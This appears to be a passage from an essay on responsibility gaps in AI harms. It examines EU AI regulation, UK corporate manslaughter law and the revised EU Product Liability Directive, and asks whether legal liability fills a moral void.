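The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. It also relaxes a general duty relevant to oversight. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

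The same regulation contains an example of fragmented responsibility. It adds a prohibition, starting 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule by supplying a system that is intended to generate such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generates it. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. So if a provider has adequate safeguards and a user produces such an image by accident, neither has breached the prohibition, though other laws may apply. Legislators can leave a gap on purpose when they think everyone has done what could fairly be expected of them.

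### Liability after the harm

English prosecutors failed to convict the owner of the Herald of Free Enterprise because they could find no senior individual who was personally guilty. The UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the need to identify such a person. A company is now guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected, provided that its senior management played a substantial part in the failure. Courts can fine the company, order it to fix the fault and make it publicise the conviction.

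If the release panel's model killed someone in the UK, prosecutors would not have to show that A, B or C was guilty. They could ask whether senior managers had organised the review so badly that it would release a model all its reviewers thought unsafe. This offence is the closest the law comes to Pettit's view, since it condemns the organisation for a fault in how it works. It covers only deaths caused by gross failures, so a company whose reasonable procedure had an unlucky result would not be guilty.

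Strict liability doesn't require fault. Under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, however careful it was. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, states explicitly that software, including AI systems, is a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the older rules still apply to earlier ones.

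Several of its provisions address the difficulty of tracing responsibility through a supply chain. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If a product is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that it was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the victim shows that this is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. In the clinic's case, the child's family could claim against the company that built the dosing tool, and against the model's developer if the defect was in the model. The companies would then have to argue among themselves about their shares, which moves the dispute that Braham and van Hees worry about away from the victim, although it does not make responsibility uniform.

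The family would still have to show that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. If the clinic misused a sound product, the claim would be against the clinic under national law, usually for negligence. The directive also exempts manufacturers from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries can remove this defence in some circumstances. Where the defence applies, an epistemic void has a legal counterpart, because nobody was at fault and nobody is liable under the directive.

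### Whether liability closes a moral void

Strict liability, by design, settles who pays without settling who did wrong. A company that compensates the victims of a bad release may have done nothing blameworthy, and its payment is no evidence that it did. If every reviewer and manager had a good excuse, a judgment against the company doesn't change that.

Liability removes some of the reasons to worry about a responsibility void. Victims are compensated, and the company has a reason to prevent the next accident, which was one of Braham and van Hees's grounds for wanting somebody to be responsible. A critic such as Szigeti, who thinks nobody is at fault for a harm if no individual is, could accept both points and say that nothing is missing. Collectivists would disagree, because they think some organisations deserve blame in addition to having to pay compensation. Only a rule that depends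 on fault, like the corporate manslaughter offence, expresses that blame.

Legal duties can also prevent voids. If the law doesn't require an overseer with real authority, a company that gives its human reviewer one vote in three may honestly think it has done enough. Once the law does require one, the same arrangement breaks a rule the company knew about, and the people who designed the review have lost that excuse. A legal duty works only for risks that the people who wrote it foresaw. It can also encourage companies to do only what the rule requires, and then to treat compliance as proof that nobody was to blame.

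Insurance weakens the incentive further, since a company may find it cheaper to pay premiums than to redesign its review. Many victims also want someone to explain what happened and why, which damages do not provide, and a company can settle a claim without admitting anything. If it released a model that all three of its reviewers opposed, it still owes the people it harmed an explanation of why it used a rule that allowed the release.
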